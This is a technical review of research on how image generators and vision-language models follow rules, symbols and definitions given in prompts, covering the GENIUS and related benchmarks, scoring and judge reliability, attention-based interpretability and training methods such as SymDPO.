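Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best model overall, usually followed a rule attached to a neutral symbol or image. It scored five points higher with images than with symbols, but that difference could easily be chance because the visual task has only 60 items. SeeDream 4.5 and GPT-Image did better with symbols than with images.

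Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between tasks, because the models didn't all receive prompts in the same format. The two Nano Banana models and Bagel received text and pictures in one sequence. The other nine received the pictures separately, with labels such as "image 1" in the text. When An and colleagues tried both formats on the models that accept both, the scores differed noticeably.

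### Does the drop show fallback?

Nano Banana Pro scored 18 points lower on rules that contradict common sense than on symbolic rules, and ten of the twelve models show a drop. An and colleagues attribute it to "cognitive inertia", meaning that the models default to what they learned in training. The scores are consistent with this explanation, which would make the failure a case of fallback. A test without the definitions is also consistent with it. When Nano Banana Pro received only the final instruction, its rule compliance fell sharply on the prior-conflicting items, so the definitions had counteracted the familiar meaning to some extent.

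But the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in conflict. To follow the blue square, a model has to find an object and delete it. To draw the seesaw, it has to read the colours, work out which ball is heavier and which way the seesaw tips, and then draw it that way. A model with no expectations about weight might still do worse on the seesaw. The score also doesn't show whether a wrong picture is a fallback answer, such as a seesaw that tips towards the big blue ball, or some other mistake, such as a level seesaw or one with three balls.

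A fairer comparison would use the same seesaw twice, once with the colour rule and once with an ordinary rule, such as "both balls are solid steel". It would also include a count of the failures that show the ordinary outcome.

The low scores for double meanings are even weaker evidence of fallback. Bagel trails Nano Banana Pro by 42 points on symbolic rules but by only two on double meanings, which suggests that whatever makes Nano Banana Pro better at rules hardly helps with double meanings. Removing the context lowered Nano Banana Pro's score less on this task than on the others. An and colleagues suggest that this is because a model sometimes finds the right meaning by luck, and because the task is so hard that the score is already low with the context.

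### How an image can ignore the rule and earn 40 points

The overall score combines rule compliance, visual consistency and aesthetic quality in the ratio 6 : 3.5 : 0.5. Suppose a model redraws the desk from a slightly different angle, keeps every object recognisable, makes the picture look professional and leaves the lamp where it was. It gets nothing for the rule and full marks for the rest:

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 100 = 40$$

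A model that did this on every item would score 40 overall without following a single rule. Eight of the twelve models scored lower than that, including all seven open ones. Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score, 57.2.

An unchanged copy of the photograph scores much lower. An and colleagues noticed that some open models, including Bagel and GLM-Image, returned the reference picture unaltered, so the team set visual consistency to zero for exact copies. A copy can get at most 5 points, for looking good. The check requires a pixel-for-pixel match, though, so it would miss a lightly redrawn desk.

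Rule compliance is the figure to compare, because the overall score is a poor measure of whether a model follows definitions. The overall score also includes consistency, which reasonably gets some weight because a user who asks for the lamp to disappear doesn't want a different desk. Aesthetic quality indicates almost nothing about rule compliance. On double meanings, Nano Banana Pro scored 95.0% for aesthetic quality and 35.5% for rule compliance.

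### Two judges and a duplicated result

To check Gemini's ratings, An and colleagues had five people rate 100 pictures from Nano Banana Pro and Bagel. Gemini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.96 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.97 for Bagel, and differed by an average of 0.06 to 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 2. If the correlation pools all three scores, Gemini could achieve some of it just by rating appearance higher than rule-following, since the pictures usually look good and often break the rule. The small average differences are better evidence that Gemini's ratings match people's.

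A different judge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ranked the twelve models in almost the same order but gave lower marks. Nano Banana Pro's marks fell much more on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Symbolic rule | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| Visual rule | 76.7% | 74.1% |
| Prior-conflicting rule | 53.0% | 28.2% |
| Double meaning | 35.5% | 27.3% |

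The gap between symbolic and prior-conflicting rules is therefore 18 points according to one judge and 42 according to the other. Qwen may be stricter about these rules, or it may mark a correct picture as wrong because it looks wrong by ordinary standards, which would be fallback in the judge. An and colleagues compared only Gemini's judgments with people's, using 100 pictures across five tasks, or roughly 20 for this one. The finding that models do worse when a rule contradicts common sense seems secure, but how much worse is uncertain.

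The Qwen-Image row of the main results also probably contains a copying error. Alibaba's model has identical scores on implicit patterns and symbolic rules, at 36.18% for rule compliance, 27.69% for consistency and 71.05% for aesthetics. Three matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the two tasks have different scores under the second judge.

Qwen-Image's symbolic scores are probably genuine, and someone probably copied them into the implicit-pattern columns by mistake. Each item is worth up to two marks, and 36.18% is 110 marks out of 304, the maximum for the symbolic task if one of its 153 items is missing. The implicit-pattern task has 86 items, so the nearest possible scores there are 36.05% and 36.63%. The error doesn't affect the comparison between neutral and conflicting rules, but Qwen-Image's score for implicit patterns is best ignored.

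### The same scene under different laws

*GENIUS* lacks a matched comparison, but one exists for a related problem. For *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,092 sets of three prompts about physics, biology, chemistry, geography and society. In each set, one prompt follows the ordinary laws, another changes a law and describes the result, and the last changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. An invented set might ask for a dropped apple, then an apple lying on the ceiling because gravity pulls upwards, then a dropped apple in a room where gravity pulls upwards.

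Scores run from 0 to 1, and these come from Gemini 3 Pro as judge.

| Model | Ordinary law | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Bagel with reasoning | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Bagel | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

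Nano Banana Pro lost 17 points when the law changed, even though the prompt described the result, and another 9 when it had to infer the result. Bagel lost 44 points and then another 14. So models have trouble drawing something that contradicts expectations even when they don't have to deduce it. This is better evidence for fallback than the difference between tasks in *GENIUS*, because the scene stays the same.

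The scoring exaggerates the losses, however. When a model scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scene, Lei and colleagues set its scores for the other two versions to zero. This is a reasonable way to exclude lucky successes, but it lowers the scores in the later columns regardless of what the model draws for those versions. The effect is largest for weak models like Bagel, which fail more of the ordinary scenes.

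The two judge models may also be less reliable on pictures with changed laws. Their agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 and 0.76 overall but only 0.58 to 0.70 on these pictures. This gives more reason to doubt the judges of the prior-conflicting task.

Lei and colleagues also tried to separate rules from visual clutter. They wrote 198 prompts with simple abstract elements and 33 rules, and changed the rules, for example by making gravity point left. Ten open models did badly even with ordinary rules, scoring between 0.19 and 0.61. Changing the rules lowered the scores of nine of them by 0.08 or less. Bagel's score, for instance, fell from 0.29 to 0.22.

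A model can therefore score low on an unfamiliar rule for reasons that have little to do with its unfamiliarity. Bagel scored 22.3% on the prior-conflicting items in *GENIUS*, where the rule contradicts common sense, but it follows ordinary rules so badly that it would fail many of these items even if it could set common sense aside.

These ten models can draw unusual combinations when no rule is involved. They scored 0.80 to 0.90 on pairs of things that rarely appear together and 0.92 to 0.99 on common pairs. Replacing the names of objects and attributes with descriptions raised scores under changed laws by 0.01 to 0.09, so the familiar names do seem to make the models favour the usual appearance, but only slightly.

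Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they prepared their pictures of animals with too many or too few legs. They rejected many pictures and consider this consistent with image generators preferring familiar attributes, though they also rejected pictures for being ambiguous or badly drawn.

### Picking the right picture and drawing it

An and colleagues ran several tests to find out why models fail on *GENIUS*. In one, they gave Nano Banana Pro and Bagel hints written by people, first in words only and then with pictures added. Both models improved substantially, Nano Banana Pro much more than Bagel.

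The models' own planning and reflection helped much less, each bringing only marginal gains. Planning meant turning on a model's reasoning before it drew. In reflection, the model assessed its first picture and used the assessment to draw another.

An and colleagues also turned the drawing tasks into multiple-choice questions about what the right picture would look like. Each question had one correct option, taken from the marking notes, and three wrong ones. Models often chose the right option for items they drew wrongly, which An and colleagues describe as knowing but being unable to draw.

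The paper draws two conclusions from these tests that seem to contradict each other. Its abstract attributes the models' failures to "limited context comprehension rather than insufficient intrinsic generative capability", while its discussion of the multiple-choice questions attributes them to an "execution gap rather than comprehension deficits".

Part of the conflict comes from the word "comprehension". A model that picks "a desk with no lamp" from four options has recognised the right answer. It may not have been able to come up with that answer, and it needs to come up with it in order to draw it. The options also make guessing easy. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its score is

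$$k + 0.25\,(1-k)$$

A score of 70% would then mean that the model got 60% of the answers right without guessing, so the apparent gap between recognizing the right answer and drawing it would shrink by ten points. Poorly chosen wrong options would inflate the score further.

There are also two possible explanations for why the hints help. If a hint describes the finished picture, it replaces the definition with a plain instruction, so the improvement may show how much the model lost by having to interpret the rule, which would support the abstract. But the model might interpret the rule correctly and fail to pass the result to the part that draws, and the same hint would then help by giving that part a usable instruction. An and colleagues suggest something like this when they say that understanding may not reach the image decoder effectively.

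To settle the question, a researcher could ask the model to describe the target picture, without giving it options to choose from, and then to draw it. The researcher would also ask the model to draw from that description in a new prompt that leaves out the rule but keeps any reference photographs.

| Model's own description | Picture from the original prompt | Picture from the description | Likely obstacle |
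|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Interpreting the rule |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Using the interpretation while drawing |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Drawing the picture |

The planning results already give some evidence about the middle row. A model that plans produces a kind of description before it draws. If its plans were usually right and it only needed the answer in words, planning should have helped about as much as hints did. It didn't, so the plans were probably often wrong or too vague, or the models made little use of them when drawing. Reflection raises a similar doubt. A model that can work out what the picture should show should also detect that the lamp is still there, though it may not be able to correct the mistake.

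Both of the paper's conclusions could therefore be partly right. Models recognise the right picture more often than they can specify it, and weaker models also have trouble drawing it when someone else specifies it. Hints help Bagel less, which fits this. An and colleagues favour a further explanation, that Bagel's attention mechanism spreads its attention badly over the prompt.

### Some of the gap has nothing to do with rules

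Models draw pictures less accurately than they answer questions about them, even when the prompt defines nothing new. In *Unison*, Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures with matching captions. Each model answered questions about a picture, such as how many people it shows. The model then drew its own picture from the caption, and a judge model answered the same questions about the drawing.

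| Model | Answered correctly | Drawn correctly | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.6% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
| Bagel | 96.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% |

Because Liu and colleagues used the same questions to test understanding and drawing, the last column shows how often a model understood a detail but failed to draw it. Gemini 3 Pro did this on 98.3 − 86.9 = 11.4% of the questions, and Bagel on 15.7%. They drew a detail correctly but misunderstood it in only 1.2% and 2.2% of cases, respectively.

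So a gap of 10 to 15 points is normal, and only the part of a *GENIUS* gap beyond that can be due to the rules. That part is probably large for Bagel, which drew 82.5% of ordinary details correctly but scored below 34% for rule compliance on every *GENIUS* task. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Liu and colleagues mark one detail at a time, while the *GENIUS* judge gives full marks only if everything in the note is right. Still, they make it unlikely that Bagel failed mainly because it can't draw the objects.

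### Newer image models and borrowed plans

*GENIUS* tested models from January 2026 or earlier. The closest evidence on later models is *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which uses 801 very hard prompts collected in October. The prompts don't define symbols, but one group goes against common sense, for example by asking for a football team that celebrates coming last. Another group uses established notation, such as circuit diagrams and sheet music. A picture counts towards the scores below only if it meets every hard requirement.

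| System | All prompts | Against common sense | Notation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 14.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 33.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5% | 38.4% | 45.5% |

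OpenAI's image models have improved with each release. On prompts that go against common sense, GPT-Image-1 scored 7.0%, version 1.5 scored 10.1%, and the next two scored 14.0% and 23.0%. But Nano Banana Pro beat all the newer image models. Prompts against common sense were no harder than the average prompt in this collection, but this is weak evidence about fallback because Hu and colleagues chose difficult prompts of every kind.

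The most interesting result for definitions is that the overall score more than doubled when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. An and colleagues, by contrast, found that planning brought almost no improvement.

The difference probably depends on who makes the plan and what the task requires. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. A strong language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives are enough, so the image model only has to draw them. On prompts with such hidden calculations, this kind of rewriting raised the score from 6.5% to 55.8%. A weaker rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score almost unchanged, so rewriting helps only if it supplies something the image model couldn't work out, as the human hints in *GENIUS* did.

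Rewriting helped less on prompts that contradict common sense, where the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. This agrees with Lei and colleagues, who found that models still had trouble when the prompt described the outcome. A better planner can work out what a rule implies, but the image model still has to draw the result, such as a losing team celebrating. On spatial prompts, rewriting lowered the score from 18.4% to 12.5%.

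GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page whose code draws the picture instead of using image generation. It got the best results in the table, though its pictures were less attractive. It also had internet access, which the image models may not have had. Code lets a model place exactly 23 dice or tip a seesaw to a chosen side, and the result is less likely to be swayed by a familiar picture. This method may be more dependable for rules about simple shapes, but it would be of little use for convincingly removing a lamp from a photograph.

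### Drawing by a rule that examples show

Most of the prompts so far state their rules. When a prompt gives examples instead, the model has to infer the rule before it can draw by it. This adds the kind of ambiguity seen in the vanishing mug case to the problems above.

CoBSAT, a 2024 benchmark with ten tasks, was an early test of this. A prompt might pair the word "car" with a picture of a red car and the word "box" with one of a red box, then give only the word "book". The right response is a picture of a red book, although the word "red" never appears. This was very hard for models of the time, though further training and step-by-step prompting both helped. The inferred attribute is always familiar, so the benchmark tests whether a model can find a pattern and draw it, but not whether it can accept a new meaning.

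*UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that come closer to definitions. In fast concept generation, the prompt introduces a new word for a concept the model hasn't seen, and the model has to draw it. This is the drawing counterpart of learning the name "blomwich". In analogical editing, the demonstrations all show the same change without stating it, and the model applies it to a new picture. The benchmark has 1,250 test episodes at six levels, from simple perception to judgments of quality, and compares prompts with zero to eight demonstrations.

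Xu and colleagues report that extra demonstrations can help a unified model on tasks where it has to find a rule, but can distract it on tasks that depend mainly on perception. They also report that tasks at the same level respond to extra examples in similar ways. A writer who defines a symbol by examples therefore can't assume that eight examples will work better than four. The researchers also trained a model on 766,868 demonstration episodes and report that it matched or beat larger models on most of the understanding tasks, but this claim doesn't cover drawing.

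A single pair of pictures can be the whole instruction. In *CrossPair* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model sees a picture before and after a change and must make the same change to a new picture. Zhao and colleagues point out that this works only if the model can separate the change from the scene that shows it. After training on many kinds of change, their model also scored better overall on kinds left out of the training.

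A rule is also harder to guess when the model has to draw the answer than when it chooses from a list. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) takes puzzles from existing visual reasoning tests, removes the answer options, and has the model infer the hidden rule and draw the answer. The model therefore cannot succeed by eliminating three implausible options, a weakness of the multiple-choice questions in *GENIUS*.

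*GenPuzzle* (2026), a set of 2,005 problems that a model answers by drawing, likewise finds that models produce polished pictures much more reliably than logically correct ones. A wrong drawing can show which rule a model inferred, such as "remove mugs", but when a model returns the photograph unchanged, it's unclear whether it inferred the wrong rule or failed to carry out the right one.

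## What happens inside the model, and what training changes

A wrong answer often has several possible explanations, so some researchers look inside the model to find where it loses a definition. Wang and Li did this with the odd-one-out puzzles described earlier, in which demonstrations show whether to judge by shape or by colour. They presented each puzzle both as a sentence and as a picture, and tested four open models on 1,000 puzzles.

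| Model | No examples, text | No examples, pictures | Four examples, text | Four examples, pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.8% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 89.7% | 78.8% |

With four examples, every model scored 4 to 25 points lower on pictures than on text. Without examples, scores were similar for both formats, which Wang and Li take as a sign that the models have particular trouble learning from pictures.

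The scores without examples can understate the difference between how well a model reads text and how well it reads pictures, though. Those prompts don't specify whether to name a colour or a shape, so a model that reads every puzzle perfectly should still be right only half the time. Doubling a score therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the model could read the puzzle. For Gemma-3 12B, that is 98.8% for text and 89.2% for pictures, a difference that could account for about half of the 18.5-point gap with examples. By the same estimate, misreading could explain the whole gap for the larger Qwen model but none of it for the smaller one. The smaller Qwen model is the clearest case of trouble with learning from pictures, but its text score more than doubled with examples, so something besides the missing instruction must also have lowered its score without them.

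### From the examples to the answer

Wang and Li tracked attention through the layers to find out where the smaller models go wrong. Each demonstration ends with its label, such as "gray". In the early layers, attention from the label was scattered over the picture. It concentrated on the correct odd object in the middle layers, then spread out again in later ones. This happened whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

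Wang and Li then measured attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, to the demonstrations' labels and odd objects. This attention was close to zero in the middle layers and rose only in later ones. They conclude that the model works out the rule in the middle layers but doesn't reliably apply it to the new picture, because the rule has degraded by the time the answer position draws on the demonstrations. They found the same pattern with 50 questions about more realistic images.

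The attention measurements don't quite show this. When the word "gray" attends to a gray object, the model has matched a word with the thing it names. To infer the rule "judge by colour", it must also represent the fact that all four labels are colours. A model could match every label correctly without doing this. Fading attention also doesn't mean that the information is gone. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector already at a position, so information added at the label's position in the middle layers may still be there later. Trying to read the rule from the label's vector at each layer would be a more convincing test.

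Wang and Li also forced the models to spread attention evenly over the image tokens. Accuracy with four examples fell to between 45% and 52% in three models, about what a model would score if it could still describe the odd object but could no longer identify which feature to name. Gemma-3 27B's accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that the change broke the model more generally. The test shows that the models need focused attention to pictures, but it doesn't isolate the role of the middle layers.

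Their proposed remedy is a better test of the explanation. It finds the layer where the labels' attention is most concentrated, selects the image tokens that stand out there, and strengthens the answer position's attention to those tokens in later layers. If weak transfer from the examples caused most of the errors and the remedy repaired it, scores should rise a lot. Across four models and four tasks, the largest gain was 1.1 points. Two scores didn't change, and six of the gains amount to one question out of 290. Either the remedy repairs very little of the transfer, or weak transfer isn't the main cause of the errors.

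Wang and colleagues blocked the tokens that identified an animal and showed that attention does cause some errors in other settings. But those tokens supported a wrong answer, while the odd-one-out puzzles require the model to find and apply a rule.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

A model's vectors can also show whether a prompt has changed what a word stands for. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) studied this with text alone. They placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then made a list of words by repeatedly stepping to a random neighbour on the grid, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt never described the grid, so the model could learn the arrangement only from which words followed which.

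With enough of the list in the prompt, the words' vectors formed a grid too. To measure this, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the vectors of neighbouring words move closer together. It reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. (Identical vectors for every word would also give zero energy, but the words' vectors stayed distinct.)

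The most relevant result for conflicting symbols comes from Park and colleagues, who put the seven days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The model's vectors for the days kept the calendar order in the two directions along which they varied most, and showed the new order in the next two. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. A familiar meaning can therefore remain prominent inside a model that is following the prompt, so finding it isn't evidence that the model has fallen back on it.

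It is less clear whether the rearranged vectors produce the right predictions. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler mechanism. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Words that follow each other in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so this copying gives valid answers without a map of it. The paper reports that disabling the attention heads that do the copying makes the model substantially worse at the task.

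Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it because accuracy didn't rise the way perfect copying would predict. By their formula, a list of 50 words would include a given word of the 16 with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{50} \approx 0.96$$

so a perfect copier would need little context. But this doesn't rule out a copier that needs to see a pair several times before it repeats it reliably.

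### Information the model has but can't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a map for other purposes, again with text only. They first confirmed the rearrangement in three versions of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2 13B, all open models. They then varied where the list of words appeared. The models reliably continued the list with a valid word when it formed the start of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

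Copying would explain this difference. A model that copies by finding earlier appearances of the current word can do so easily when the last word of the list comes right before the answer. When formatting tokens come in between, the current token is no longer a word from the list. The vectors contained the map in both cases, but the map may not have produced the correct answers.

A harder test added examples after the list, each pairing a word with the one two squares below it. Such words never appear next to each other in the list, so the model can't copy the answer and has to use the map. The open models mostly failed. Their best result, about 40% on the four-by-four grid, may overstate their ability, because that grid has only eight such pairs and the six examples use 12 of its 16 words. Apart from the word in the question, only three words are left, so a model that picked one of them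 at random would be right a third of the time.

When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the smaller grid. They could evidently infer the rule from the examples once they had a usable description of the grid. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given coordinates, the two Gemini models made almost no errors. Newer models may well do better, but the difference in accuracy between stated and implied arrangements holds for the models tested.

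Lepori and colleagues call information "inert" when researchers can find it in a model's vectors but it doesn't affect the answer. Something similar probably happened in Shahgir and colleagues' experiments, where models mismatched squiggles. If a blue square means "remove", stating this in the prompt is safer than relying on a pattern the model could have detected.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

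Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that including some text in the prompt gives exactly the same output as leaving that text out and making a particular change to the model's weights.

Take one position in the prompt, such as the blue square on the lamp. Let $a$ be the vector that attention produces there without the definition, and $a'$ the vector it produces with it. The difference is $\delta = a' - a$. The next part of the model multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$, so with the definition the result is

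$$W a' = W a + W\delta$$

Now take the definition away and look for a matrix $M$ that makes up for it when added to $W$. It has to satisfy

$$(W + M)\,a = W a + W\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M a = W\delta$$

One solution is

$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{a^\top a}$$

Multiplying this $M$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^\top a$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The formula works whenever $a$ isn't zero, and of all the solutions it makes the smallest change to $W$.

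A small example makes this concrete. Suppose that $a = (1, 0)$ without the definition and $a' = (1, 1)$ with it, and that $W$ doubles the first entry and triples the second. With the definition, the result is $(2, 3)$. The formula gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + M)\,a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

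The model never calculates $M$, and its stored weights don't change. Because $M$ depends on $a$, which differs from one position to the next, defining a blue square as "remove" corresponds to a different edit at every position.

Dherin and colleagues extend the result to complete transformers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple numerical prediction, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. They also add the prompt's tokens one at a time and show that the resulting series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent, the procedure that trains models. But as they point out, any series of additions can be written that way. Better evidence that something like learning takes place comes from their trained model, where the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual training on the same examples. That experiment also used numerical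 prediction, with no symbols or pictures.

### Testing the idea on Bagel

An and colleagues extend this identity to Bagel, one of the open models they tested on *GENIUS*. Bagel normalises its vectors and also passes them around the weight matrix, so changing the matrix alone wouldn't reproduce the effect of the context. The extended version also changes a constant term to account for what bypasses the matrix.

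They then use it to explain why Bagel fails. When they plotted Bagel's attention during picture generation, they saw irregular spikes across the whole prompt. They hypothesize that this scattered attention makes the implied weight change too weak or random to overcome what the model learned in training.

The identity itself can't support this hypothesis, because it holds whether Bagel removes the lamp or leaves it in place. Some $M$ describes the effect of the definition in either case, though not the same $M$. Dherin and colleagues note that their result holds for any prompt, and even for a model with untrained weights. The claim about scattered attention could distinguish successes from failures, but it needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of $M$ on items that Bagel gets right and items that it gets wrong. The plots would need a similar comparison, since attention might look just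 as irregular when the model succeeds.

An and colleagues instead tried to correct the attention. Their method first has Bagel list keywords for the parts of the context that matter. It then gives each position $j$ a relevance score $S_j$ for how well it matches the keywords, and adjusts the attention score $s_{ij}$ before softmax:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \lambda\,\frac{S_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the relevance scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula omits the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$ and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a position one standard deviation above the mean has its weight multiplied by about 1.65 before softmax normalizes the weights to sum to 1. The method needs no training, and because it adds to the scores, it avoids DARA's problem of lowering attention wherever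 a score is negative.

The table gives rule compliance before and after the adjustment, according to both judges.

| Task | Before, Gemini 3 Pro | After, Gemini 3 Pro | Before, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | After, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Implicit pattern | 26.7% | 39.5% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| Symbolic rule | 29.6% | 36.5% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Visual rule | 22.5% | 30.5% | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| Prior-conflicting rule | 22.3% | 23.7% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
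| Double meaning | 33.5% | 34.2% | 22.7% | 22.4% |

Correcting Bagel's scattered attention raised its score on the prior-conflicting rules by only 1.4 points, or fewer than three marks out of 202. Scores for symbols and images with no familiar meaning rose by 7 and 8 points, and both judges show the same pattern. Poor attention may therefore be part of the reason Bagel fails with neutral symbols, but these results give almost no support to the claim that it causes Bagel to fall back on familiar meanings. They don't rule that out, because Bagel may be unable to draw many of the prior-conflicting scenes even when it has the rule right.

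An and colleagues emphasise that the overall score rose by 6.2 points, but much of that gain has little to do with following rules. On the prior-conflicting task, the score for visual consistency rose from 17.2% to 36.8%, while aesthetic quality fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. Under the benchmark's weighting, the task's combined score rose by 6.8 points, and the gain in consistency alone contributes that much. Consistency may have risen only because Bagel returned fewer of the exact copies that score zero, not because it preserved objects better.

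It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Writing the keywords could have improved Bagel's pictures by itself, as hints from people did. A researcher could test this by putting the keywords in the prompt without adjusting attention. The researcher could then adjust attention with the relevance scores shuffled among the positions. If the shuffled version worked as well as the original, the gain wouldn't come from attending to the right places.

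### How training affects the use of a prompt

How a model uses its prompt depends on its training data. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* describes two competing ways for a model to match inputs to labels. It can memorise fixed pairs in its weights, or it can learn the pairs from the prompt. The model relies on the prompt when its training data are too varied to memorise efficiently.

Training on pictures can also change how a model matches a symbol with its meaning. If a prompt lists several icons and then their meanings in the same order, a model could match the third icon with the third meaning by position or by content. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing to Generalize* with puzzles that describe a red circle and a green triangle, link the circle with item A and the triangle with item B, and then ask which item goes with red.

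A small transformer trained on text puzzles with up to eight objects solved these perfectly but averaged only 37.2% on longer lists. It was then trained on puzzles that showed the objects as pictures, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. Its average on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although it had never trained on more than eight objects.

Buzeta and colleagues looked for what had changed by copying internal vectors between pairs of prompts in which position and content pointed to different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer, while the model trained on pictures relied mostly on content. They suggest that pictures discourage counting because the objects in them have no fixed order. Pictures also take up many more positions than words, which accounts for some of the gain. Adding meaningless filler tokens to the text puzzles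 raised the text-only model's score to 57.5%.

Released models show a similar difference, but its size varies a lot. On a harder text-only task about people, foods and cities, Qwen3-VL averaged 63.5% and the text model Qwen3 averaged 48.2%. The older Qwen2 pair averaged 30.8% and 30.6%. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so the small transformer gives better evidence about the effect of pictures.

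### Training with labels that mean nothing

Symbol tuning, which Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues introduced for text models in 2023, trains a model on demonstrations whose labels are arbitrary symbols. Memorised labels are useless here, so the model has to learn from the prompt what each symbol stands for.

In *SymDPO*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to pictures. They collected photographs with questions and answers, grouped similar questions together and replaced the answers in the demonstrations with unrelated strings. In one example, "rhondda" stands for "narrow" and "odwyer" for "wide". The model then gets a new photograph and has to compare it with those in the demonstrations to find the one with the same true answer, whose string it should give as its own answer.

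The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives the model a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ for the same prompt $c$. It lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ comes from the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ from a copy made before training began. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when training makes "rhondda" more likely, relative to the rejected answer, than it was at the start.

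Jia and colleagues trained three older models this way: two versions of OpenFlamingo and the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS. The next table shows results for IDEFICS with sixteen demonstrations. The caption scores measure similarity to captions written by people and aren't percentages.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary DPO | SymDPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO captions | 99.7 | 99.6 | 107.9 |
| Flickr30K captions | 64.5 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
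| VQAv2 questions | 57.0% | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| OK-VQA questions | 48.4% | 43.8% | 50.6% |
| TextVQA questions | 27.9% | 28.8% | 29.3% |

Ordinary DPO used the original answers, so the comparison shows that the arbitrary strings made a difference. Across all three models, SymDPO raised the question scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points and the caption scores by 1.5 to 8.2.

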